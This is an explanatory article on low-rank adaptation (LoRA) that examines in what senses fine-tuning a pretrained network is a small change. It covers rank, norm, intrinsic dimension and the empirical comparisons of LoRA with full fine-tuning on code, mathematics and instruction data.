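# Is Low-Rank Adaptation Enough? How Much Fine-Tuning Changes a Pretrained Network

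## What does it mean for fine-tuning to be a small change?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for retraining a large neural network on a new task. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and a large language model has billions of them. LoRA freezes them all and trains a much smaller set of extra numbers, whose effect is added to that of the weights. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the method in 2021, and it has since become the standard way to adapt a large model on modest hardware. On many tasks it does as well as retraining every weight.

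If so little training is enough, adapting a network may itself be a small change, one that mostly adjusts what the network could already do. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "small" means, because a change to a network's weights can be small in one sense and very large in another.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, a stage called pretraining. Software compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. The leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI lab Thinking Machines.

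Fine-tuning is any further training of the pretrained network on a new task or domain, and full fine-tuning can change every weight. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them (for example, 1 for a correct final answer to a math problem and 0 otherwise), and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict raw text again, but from a single domain such as Python code. The amounts of data differ greatly. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming, using an SFT dataset of 73 million tokens and a continued-pretraining corpus of 20 billion.

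Full fine-tuning is demanding mainly because it needs so much memory. For every weight being trained, the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) typically stores a gradient and running averages of past gradients. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion weights, or about 128 GB for a model of 8 billion weights. Frozen weights don't need stored gradients or running averages.

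### The weight matrices of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of its input. In Llama-2-7B, the open model that Biderman and colleagues used, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. An output matrix then turns what the first token receives into an update to its vector. The MLP block transforms each position separately. An up matrix and a gate matrix each turn the vector into a longer one. The gate matrix's output goes through a nonlinear function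 and then multiplies the up matrix's output entry by entry, which can suppress some entries and pass others. A down matrix brings the result back to the original length.

That makes seven matrices per layer, which papers abbreviate to q, k, v, o, gate, up and down. Older designs such as GPT-3 have no gate matrix and so have six. The MLP matrices hold most of the weights.

### Updates, rank and singular values

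Fine-tuning turns each weight matrix W into a new matrix W'. The weight update is the difference, ΔW = W' − W. It has the same shape as W, and researchers describe it mostly by its rank, the number of linearly independent columns it has. The output of a rank-one matrix depends only on the input's component along one direction, and is always a multiple of one fixed vector.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of such rank-one pieces, ordered by size. A 2×2 update shows how:

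```
| 2  1 |         | 1/2  1/2 |         |  1/2  -1/2 |
| 1  2 |  =  3 × | 1/2  1/2 |  +  1 × | -1/2   1/2 |
```

The first piece picks out the part of an input along the direction (1, 1) and stretches it by a factor of 3. The second picks out the part along (1, −1) and leaves its length unchanged. The multipliers 3 and 1 are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors. Both singular values are nonzero, so the rank is 2.

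The usual measure of a matrix's overall size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the squared entries sum to 10, so the norm is √10. The squared singular values also sum to 10, and the first piece contributes 9 of that. Dropping the second piece leaves a matrix with 1.5 in every position, which is the closest rank-one matrix to the original.

This matters because the small singular values of a full fine-tuning update are never exactly zero, so the update strictly has full rank. Researchers therefore use approximate counts. Biderman and colleagues, for instance, count the pieces needed to cover 90% of the update's squared size. The little matrix above needs only one, although its rank is two.

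### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to limit the rank of the update from the start. They freeze W and write the fine-tuned matrix as

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. BA has the same shape as W, but its rank cannot exceed r, because a product never has a higher rank than either of its factors. Whoever trains the model chooses r in advance, and most papers use a value between 8 and 64. The limit applies only to the change BA, so W' will normally still have full rank.

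Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, which means that at the very first step only B moves, and changes in A begin to matter as B grows. (With zeros in both, neither would ever move.)

The factor α/r scales the update BA. BA is a sum of r pieces, so without the division by r, a higher rank would also mean a larger update at the same learning rate, the setting that governs the size of each training step. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, and Thinking Machines found that the learning curves for different ranks then coincide at the start of training. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for every rank, while Biderman and colleagues set α = 2r, which cancels the division, and found this choice crucial at high ranks. Different choices of α may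 explain some of the disagreement in the literature about whether rank matters.

After training, engineers can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result as an ordinary matrix. This is called merging, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. They can instead keep A and B, together called the adapter, in a separate file, so that one copy of the frozen model can serve many tasks. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

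A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank r = 16, LoRA's matrices B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix contains. For a d × k matrix, LoRA trains (d + k)r numbers instead of dk, so the saving for the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix disappears at r = 2,048.

The number of parameters LoRA trains, relative to the size of the whole model, depends on the rank and on how many matrices get an adapter. With adapters on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines counts about 3 million trained parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, which is nearly a tenth of the model's size.

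### Six meanings of "small"

The number of trained parameters decides how much memory training takes. It leaves the update itself largely open, and when people call fine-tuning a small change they may mean any of six things:

- training few parameters
- changing few entries of W (a sparse update)
- an update of low rank
- an update with a small norm
- little change in the model's outputs
- no new mechanism inside the network

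Tiny matrices are enough to pull several of these apart.

| ΔW, row by row | Entries changed | Rank | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100), (100, 100) | 4 of 4 | 1 | 200 |
| (0.02, 0.01), (0.01, 0.02) | 4 of 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
| (5, 0), (0, 5) | 2 of 4 | 2 | 7.1 |

The largest update in the table has the lowest rank, and the smallest has full rank. The diagonal matrix in the last row changes the fewest entries but still has full rank. In a matrix of realistic size, 4,096 × 4,096, a diagonal update changes only 0.02% of the entries, yet its rank is 4,096, so no adapter of lower rank can reproduce it. A rank-one adapter on the same matrix trains 8,192 numbers and usually changes all 16.8 million entries.

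Training few parameters also doesn't force the rank to be low. If we fix a random matrix and train only a single number that multiplies it, the update has full rank with one trained parameter. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains how several descendants of LoRA achieve higher ranks while still training few parameters. VeRA freezes random versions of A and B, shares them across the network and trains only vectors that rescale them, so it can use a much higher rank for the same number of trained parameters. ReLoRA repeatedly merges an adapter into W and starts a new one. The adapters' ranks can add up, so the total change may have a far higher rank than any one of them.

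### Small updates with large effects

The size of a fine-tuning update is usually measured relative to the size of the pretrained matrix, as the ratio of their norms, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured this ratio for seven pairs of open models, each made up of a pretrained base model and the instruction-following model its makers derived from it. The updates were between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights. This range does not hold for all fine-tuning, since models trained for much longer on code or mathematics had updates about as large as the weights themselves.

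An update that changes the weights by a few percent can turn a base model into a working assistant or ruin it, depending on the update's direction. Altaf tested this on one small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, by adding to each attention and MLP matrix a random matrix with the same norm as the real update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. In a further run, the random update had exactly the same singular values as the real one, and therefore the same norm and the same rank by any measure, so only its directions were random. Accuracy was 5.8%. The real update produces the instruction-following model, which scores 64.5%, though with a different prompt format.

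Sparse changes can be just as drastic. Some models depend entirely on a handful of "super weights", which are single entries in the down matrices. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting these weights to zero in the open model OLMo-1B raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.) In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect.

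The same researchers then trained the super weights and froze everything else. Training 4,096 entries this way lowered OLMo-1B's score on a four-choice science test from 60.7% to 26.3%, about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 random entries of the down matrices instead raised the score from 60.7% to 64.2%. They used one learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have prevented the drop, but the comparison still shows that the number of trained parameters predicts very little unless we also know which parameters they are.

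### Measuring change in outputs

If the same norm can go with such different results, one might prefer to measure the results directly. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next token, and the standard way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as P gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. If the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence with the fine-tuned model as P is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 using natural logarithms. With the roles reversed it is 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric, and papers differ on which model they use as P.

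An update can have a large norm and still produce no KL divergence. Suppose we add the update with 100 in every position, from the table above, to the last matrix of a model with only two tokens. This adds the same amount to both tokens' scores. Probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so the KL divergence is exactly zero, even though the update has a norm of 200. A tiny change to the weights can also alter the text a model writes. When two tokens are almost tied, it can swap their order while the KL divergence at that position stays close to zero. A model that always picks the most likely token then writes a different one, and everything after it may differ too.

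With real models, researchers average the KL divergence over many inputs. *SliceFine* (2025), which studies a method that trains slices of the weight matrices, reports this average between a fine-tuned text classifier and its starting point. Two tasks that needed only rank 1 showed little divergence, while two that gained from higher ranks showed more. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) measures size and behaviour separately, plotting the norm of LoRA updates against the change in predicted tokens as RL proceeds. KL becomes infinite or undefined when Q gives no probability to a token that P allows, which can happen when software stores only the most likely tokens. For this reason, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the related Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare a base model with its RL-trained versions token by token. This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two and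 is always finite.

The size of the change also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A fine-tuned model can behave almost as before on most text and very differently on the new task, or the reverse. Experiments in *RL's Razor* (2025) suggest that the two changes are linked. Divergence from the base model, measured on the new task alone, predicted how much the model forgot elsewhere, and in a small image-classification experiment, SFT and RL followed the same curve relating divergence to forgetting. The link looks looser in the language models of *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks was 0.52, and larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. Even a modest change in outputs on one task therefore gives only a rough idea of the change elsewhere.

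### New mechanisms

The hardest sense of "small" to define concerns how the network produces its outputs. A mechanism, or circuit, is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task, and none of the measures so far detects one. For example, the matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) ignores the second number of its input. Adding 9W, an update nine times the size of W, only makes the output ten times as large. An update with rows (0, 0.1) and (0, 0) is a tenth of the size of W, changes one entry, and has rank one, but it makes the output depend on the second number.

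Singular-value fine-tuning comes close to ruling out new directions by design, because it keeps all the singular vectors of W and trains only its singular values. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means training 4,096 numbers, fewer than LoRA needs even at rank 1, although the update can have full rank. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, applied this method to models of satellite data. Reweighting the existing directions was enough on a benchmark of radar images, where the method slightly beat full fine-tuning, with an average score of 54.8 against 53.4. It was clearly too little on a task of classifying pixels from a series of images over time, where one model reached 73.7% with it and 85.6% with full fine-tuning.

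Comparing directions in a single matrix doesn't show whether fine-tuning has created a new mechanism, because a circuit runs through many matrices and nonlinear steps. Fine-tuning might combine old directions into a new circuit, or rotate the matrices while preserving an old circuit. To tell whether a circuit is new, researchers have to trace what the components do before and after training.

### Two questions

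To test whether a restricted update is enough for a given task and amount of data, one can fine-tune one copy of the model with a low-rank or otherwise limited ΔW, fine-tune all the weights of another, and compare the results. The answer may depend on the rank, on which matrices are updated, and on whether the comparison includes only the test score or also what the model forgets.

Biderman and colleagues point out that even when full fine-tuning produces a high-rank update, a low-rank update that works may also exist. Conversely, a successful low-rank update proves that such a solution exists, but it doesn't show what full fine-tuning does to the weights or whether the pretrained network already had the ability in question.

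## Why did researchers expect a small update to be enough?

LoRA grew out of an older question about how many numbers have to be right for a network to solve a task. In 2018 a group at Uber AI Labs found a way to estimate this. Two years later, researchers at Facebook applied the method to fine-tuning and found that remarkably few numbers had to be right. The Microsoft team behind LoRA took this as a reason to try low-rank updates, though it is weaker evidence for low rank than it seems.

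### Measuring how many dimensions a task needs

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) starts with a toy problem. A list of 1,000 numbers has to meet ten conditions: the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Infinitely many lists work, and from any of them we can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the number of directions that remain, which is 10.

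Nobody can count the conditions like this for a real network, so the researchers estimate them by experiment. They write all the network's weights as one long list θ and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the random starting weights, z is a short list of m numbers that all start at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only z. Each number in z moves all the weights together along a random direction set by P. In the toy problem, this gives ten linear equations in m unknowns. Almost any random P allows a solution if m is 10, but almost none does if m is 9. The experimenter therefore raises m until training succeeds and takes that value as the intrinsic dimension.

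Li and colleagues counted training as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They had also tried to measure the dimension needed for 100%, but it varied widely and could come close to the total number of weights. The low figures that made the method famous therefore apply to solutions that may be noticeably worse than those from full training.

With that threshold, a network with 199,210 weights needed only about 750 dimensions to classify the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and a smaller convolutional network needed 290. Most of the extra weights in larger networks made solutions more plentiful but barely changed the intrinsic dimension. Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

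Other tasks had a much higher intrinsic dimension. The estimate for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was over 500,000 for a network of 1.2 million weights. When the researchers shuffled the MNIST labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, the dimension rose to 190,000. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the task and the network, and it isn't always low.

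*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) later defined intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. The paper also bounds it for simple two-layer networks. If D is the number of inputs, R the number of neurons the task requires and M the number the network has, the intrinsic dimension lies between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. Each spare neuron adds D + 2 parameters to the network but raises each bound by only 1, which fits the experiments on networks of different sizes.

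Under this definition, intrinsic dimension measures how widely solutions spread through the space of weights. If we accept only the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the network computes the same function as before, but the intrinsic dimension rises to the full number of parameters because the accepted solutions now occupy a bounded region, which a random plane can miss.

### From training to fine-tuning

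Engineers were fine-tuning hundreds of millions of weights on only a few thousand labelled examples, and the resulting models still did well on new inputs. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) proposed that this works because the task left to learn after pretraining has a very low intrinsic dimension. They used the same formula, θ = θ₀ + Pz, but with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For a model with 355 million weights, storing an ordinary random P for 1,000 dimensions would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the matrix.

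Their best-known result is for RoBERTa-Large, a language model of that size, on MRPC, a dataset of about 3,700 training examples in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. That version of the method includes a trainable scale factor for each layer, and without those factors it took 322 numbers. On QQP, a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions, the figure was 774.

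Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large scores about 91% on MRPC, so training the 207 numbers had to reach about 82%. That is nine points lower, but still well above the 50% a coin flip gives. Random directions are a crude choice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think better-chosen ones would probably need even fewer numbers.

To find out where the low dimension comes from, they then pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, saved it every 10,000 steps, and measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks at each point. The dimension kept falling as pretraining went on, although pretraining never used the data for those tasks. Harder tasks had higher dimensions throughout. ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool models, had a much higher dimension than classifying restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative.

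Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. The evidence is less direct, because training a series of models that differed only in size would have cost too much. The comparison instead used existing models such as BERT, T5 and XLNet, which also differ in training data and method. The trend was still strong, and it appeared on other datasets too.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret pretraining as a form of compression, in which a better pretrained model needs less added information to specify a new task. The 207 numbers for MRPC fit in under a kilobyte, though they are useless without RoBERTa. The researchers also derive a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. This bound depends on the number of trained dimensions, not the number of weights, and covers only models trained through z. They thought their experiments suggested that ordinary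 fine-tuning also stays within such a small space, but this was still an open question.

### The low-rank hypothesis

Hu and colleagues cite both papers as their inspiration, but their hypothesis is about a different quantity, the rank of the change in each weight matrix. They proposed that this "intrinsic rank" is low during fine-tuning, and LoRA builds in that assumption by allowing only low-rank changes. They adapted only attention matrices, usually the query and value matrices, and compared the results with full fine-tuning.

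| Model | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Parameters LoRA trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | GLUE, average | 86.4 | 87.2 | 0.3 million of 125 million |
| RoBERTa-Large | GLUE, average | 88.9 | 89.0 | 0.8 million of 355 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | E2E, BLEU score | 68.2 | 70.4 | 0.35 million of 355 million |
| GPT-3 | WikiSQL, accuracy | 73.8 | 73.4 | 4.7 million of 175 billion |
| GPT-3 | MNLI, accuracy | 89.5 | 91.7 | 4.7 million of 175 billion |

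GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MRPC and QQP. In E2E, the model turns a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, and BLEU measures how closely it matches sentences written by people. In WikiSQL, the model translates questions into database queries. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

LoRA's small leads over full fine-tuning are weak evidence that it works better. For RoBERTa-Base, the lead comes entirely from RTE, a small dataset on which LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning 78.7. On the other seven GLUE tasks, LoRA averages 87.3 and full fine-tuning 87.4. Also, many of the full fine-tuning scores come from earlier publications, while the LoRA scores come from the best epoch (pass through the training data) of each run.

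A method looks better than it is when researchers choose its best checkpoint using the same data they use for the final score. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022) found this practice in much of the early work on training few parameters and tested its effect on four methods, including LoRA. Prefix tuning, another of the four, gained about 10% from it on RTE. The GPT-3 results are harder to explain this way, because Hu and colleagues ran the full fine-tuning themselves and tuned the learning rate for every method.

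The update to GPT-3 had very few trained parameters and a very low rank, but it changed the model's behaviour a great deal. With six worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised the score to 91.7%.

### Comparing updates of different ranks

The stronger evidence for the hypothesis came from varying the rank. With adapters on GPT-3's query and value matrices, accuracy on WikiSQL was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the noise. GPT-2 Medium needed a slightly higher rank. Its loss on E2E fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16, then hardly changed up to rank 1,024.

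If extra rank doesn't help, the extra directions may do nothing. To check, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 once at rank 8 and once at rank 64, and took the singular vectors of each learned matrix A, ordered from strongest to weakest. These vectors are the input directions the update responds to. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of these directions on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (one set lies within the other). For two single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

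The strongest directions of the two runs overlapped by more than 0.5, whereas two random directions in GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.0001 on average. The weaker directions did not overlap much. Two rank-64 runs with different random starting points also shared some of their strongest directions. Hu and colleagues concluded that the top few directions are the most useful and that the rest may be mostly noise from training.

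Both sides of this comparison are LoRA runs, though, so it doesn't show what full fine-tuning would have done. It also doesn't fully establish what the task needs. A later survey by Li, Zhang and Giannakis reports that when LoRA learned updates at rank 32 in a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, nearly all of their squared size lay in a single rank-one piece. A variant called PoLAR, which keeps the adapter's directions nearly perpendicular to one another, spread its updates over substantially more directions on the same tasks. Li, Zhang and Giannakis take this as a sign that LoRA often leaves much of its allotted rank unused. So when LoRA runs of different ranks share one strong direction, part of the reason may be how LoRA trains.

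### Does the update amplify what was already there?

Hu and colleagues also compared the update with the pretrained matrix W. They took a query matrix with a Frobenius norm of 61.95, from the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers, and looked only at the part of it that lies in the directions of a rank-4 update.

| Four directions taken from | Norm of that part of W |
|---|---|
| W itself (its strongest) | 21.67 |
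| the LoRA update | 0.32 |
| a random matrix | 0.02 |

W therefore has little weight in the update's directions, though still 16 times as much as in random ones. The update's norm is 6.91, which is 21.5 times W's norm of 0.32 in those directions. Hu and colleagues call this ratio the amplification factor. They interpret this to mean that pretraining had already learned features that matter for the task but given them little weight, and that LoRA amplifies them. At rank 64 the factor was only about 2, which they take as further evidence that only a few directions matter.

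The word "amplification" goes beyond the measurement, which compares sizes only. Suppose that, in the update's own directions, the two matrices look like this:

```
ΔW = | 2  0 |        W = | 0    0.1 |
     | 0  1 |            | 0.1  0   |
```

The norms are 2.24 and 0.14, so the amplification factor is about 16. But W sends the first input to the second output and the second input to the first output, while the update sends the first input to the first output and the second to the second. The update adds connections that W doesn't have in these directions, and the factor would be the same if it strengthened existing ones. The GPT-3 figures show that the update lies in directions where W is weak but not absent, which is compatible with amplification but doesn't establish it.

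### Few dimensions do not mean low rank

Intrinsic dimension and rank are independent quantities. A fixed random matrix scaled by a single trained number has full rank, while a rank-one adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 8,192 numbers. LoRA's success made it easy to confuse the two. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), for instance, describes the finding that a few parameters reach 90% of full performance as support for low intrinsic rank.

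One might still hope that tasks with a low intrinsic dimension always have some low-rank solution, or the reverse. Neither holds in general:

- Suppose exactly one update solves a task, and it has rank one. A random subspace will almost surely miss it unless it contains all 16.8 million dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension is as high as it can be.
- Suppose every invertible update solves a task and no other update does. Then a single random direction is enough, because any nonzero multiple of a random matrix is almost certainly invertible. But no update with a rank below 4,096 will work.

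Real tasks are unlikely to be this extreme, but the same point applies to the original experiments. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained 207 numbers, the change to each of RoBERTa's matrices was a weighted sum of fixed random patterns, and such a sum usually has a high rank. So the updates whose success inspired LoRA had few parameters but probably high rank.

A simpler explanation for LoRA's early results is that it trained more than enough parameters. On RoBERTa-Large it trained about 800,000 numbers, nearly 4,000 times as many as the 207 that had reached the 90% mark on MRPC. If a task imposes only a few hundred conditions on the weights, a low-rank update with thousands of adjustable numbers per matrix can usually meet them. This isn't guaranteed, because the conditions are no longer linear in the trained numbers, but it means LoRA can work even if low rank is not a property of the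 task.

Later methods treat low rank and low dimension as separate limits on the update. *Uni-LoRA* (2025) applies both. It puts all the entries of LoRA's matrices A and B into one long list and generates that list from a much shorter one through a fixed projection, as in the 2018 experiments.

*RandLoRA* (Albert, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LoRA falls short because its updates are low-rank or because it trains too few parameters. The RandLoRA method adds up many fixed random matrices and trains only their scaling factors, which gives a full-rank update with about as many trained parameters as LoRA at rank 32. The paper compared the two methods on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, over 22 image-classification datasets. LoRA scored below full fine-tuning even at higher ranks, while RandLoRA closed the gap without training more parameters than LoRA.

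So the number of parameters did not limit LoRA's performance on CLIP. Albert and colleagues blame the low rank, which is plausible, but then a higher LoRA rank should have helped at least somewhat. Alternatively, LoRA may not have used the extra rank well, as in the Llama-2 results.

### The early tasks were easy

Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. In a footnote, they say that if a task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a small rank. The tasks they tested were much less demanding. In most GLUE tasks the model chooses one of two or three labels, and in E2E it writes a sentence or so about a restaurant.

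These tasks are easy by the standards of later models. Li, Zhang and Giannakis use GLUE as their example of "simple tasks", and mathematics and coding as their examples of challenging ones. Later comparisons were also less favourable to LoRA. The overview in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that LoRA scored 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on average across more than 100 tasks with T5-Base, which also predates LoRA, and that the gap was wider on code and mathematics.

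## When does low-rank training match full fine-tuning on example data?

Training sets for programming and mathematics can be far larger than those in LoRA's first tests. Two large comparisons on such data seem to contradict each other. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA at the usual ranks falls well short of full fine-tuning. A year later, Thinking Machines reported that LoRA learns as quickly as full fine-tuning and ends up performing as well. Most of the contradiction is explained by the very different amounts of data the two studies used to train their adapters.

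### Code and mathematics in Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on four datasets. Two were for continued pretraining, with up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or math web pages. The other two were for SFT, with 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers in one and 103 million tokens of math problems with worked solutions in the other. The SFT runs went through their data up to 16 times. The adapters covered all seven matrices in every layer, at rank 16, 64 or 256.

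The researchers tested programming with HumanEval and mathematics with GSM8K. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, and a solution counts only if it passes every test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the end of continued pretraining and after four passes through the SFT data.

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
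| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |
| Programming answers, 4 passes | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
| Math answers, 4 passes | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

In continued pretraining, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap grew with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, LoRA at rank 256 performed only as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion. Training on the mathematical web pages at rank 16 raised the base model's GSM8K score only from 14.5% to 15.8%.

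With SFT, high-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Rank 256 peaked at 49.8% on HumanEval after eight passes through the data, and full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%. On GSM8K, the best scores were 63.4% for LoRA and 64.2% for full fine-tuning. That gap is about ten problems out of 1,319 and could easily be chance. Lower ranks did nearly as well on math but clearly worse on code. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because math problems in English are closer to Llama-2's pretraining data than programming problems are.

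HumanEval is a small test, so the 3.9-point gap after continued pretraining on code amounts to about six problems. The gap is still unlikely to be a fluke, because full fine-tuning scored higher than all three LoRA ranks at each of the eight measurements, starting at 0.25 billion tokens.

They also tried a general mixture of about 326,000 examples, including conversations, science and code, which is closer to how most people use LoRA. Even rank 16 matched full fine-tuning to within one standard error on conversation quality, as graded by GPT-4, though that test has only 80 questions. On GSM8K, rank 16 peaked at 28.0%, below full fine-tuning's 32.4%, while rank 256 reached 33.5%.

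### Learning curves from rank 1 to rank 512

Thinking Machines looked for the point at which an adapter becomes too small. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each case. The data came from Tulu3, a collection of instructions with good responses, and OpenThoughts3, which contains long written-out reasoning. They made one pass through the data with each model.

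They measured log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. Log loss is more sensitive than a benchmark score. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 0.3 to 0.4, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but a benchmark score may not change.

At high ranks, the loss followed almost the same curve as with full fine-tuning, falling in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. At lower ranks, the loss followed this curve at first, then kept falling but more slowly. The lower the rank, the earlier this slowdown began.

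This pattern reconciles much of the evidence. If every rank eventually leaves the common curve, whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on whether training stops before that point. Biderman and colleagues' runs of 20 billion tokens went far past it, and Thinking Machines agree that LoRA does worse on datasets of that kind. The AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) reported the same effect on a smaller scale in a research post about a model that writes clinical notes. All ranks kept up with full fine-tuning until the training set reached 30,000 examples, when ranks 1 and 4 began to trail while rank 8 and above did not.

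Where the curves coincide, LoRA also uses less computation. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning performs three multiplications of about equal size: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to find the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller operations on A and B, which brings the total to slightly over two-thirds of the computation for full fine-tuning. The difference shrinks as the rank grows. By Thinking Machines' formula, a rank-256 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 79% of the computation. Even so, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to run slower than full fine-tuning with standard software and a fixed batch size.

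### How much information can an adapter hold?

According to Thinking Machines, low-rank training matches full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough capacity to store the information to be learned from the data. They offer a rough way to estimate both the adapter's capacity and the amount of information in the data.

They estimate the adapter's capacity at 2 bits per parameter, based on experiments in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on synthetic facts with a known amount of information. They estimate the information in the data from the log loss. A model that assigns probability p to a token can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so the total loss over a first pass through a dataset is the length of a compressed copy. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token.

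In a model with 8 billion weights, rank-16 adapters on all layers have about 44 million parameters and can hold 88 million bits. A dataset of 100 million tokens contains roughly 100 million bits, so rank 16 is slightly too small to memorise it. Rank 32, which can hold 175 million bits, is large enough.

The estimate overstates what the task requires because it counts the bits needed to reproduce the training set word for word. If the data consists of replies to customers, memorising them means storing every arbitrary choice of phrase. To write good new replies, the model needs only the company's policies, the tone and the format, which take far fewer bits. Nobody yet knows how to measure this smaller amount for real data, and Thinking Machines list it as an open question.

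*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) later tested the figure of 2 bits per parameter directly on adapters. The researchers trained adapters to memorise random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so if the trained model can encode one in 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404. The researchers added sequences until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

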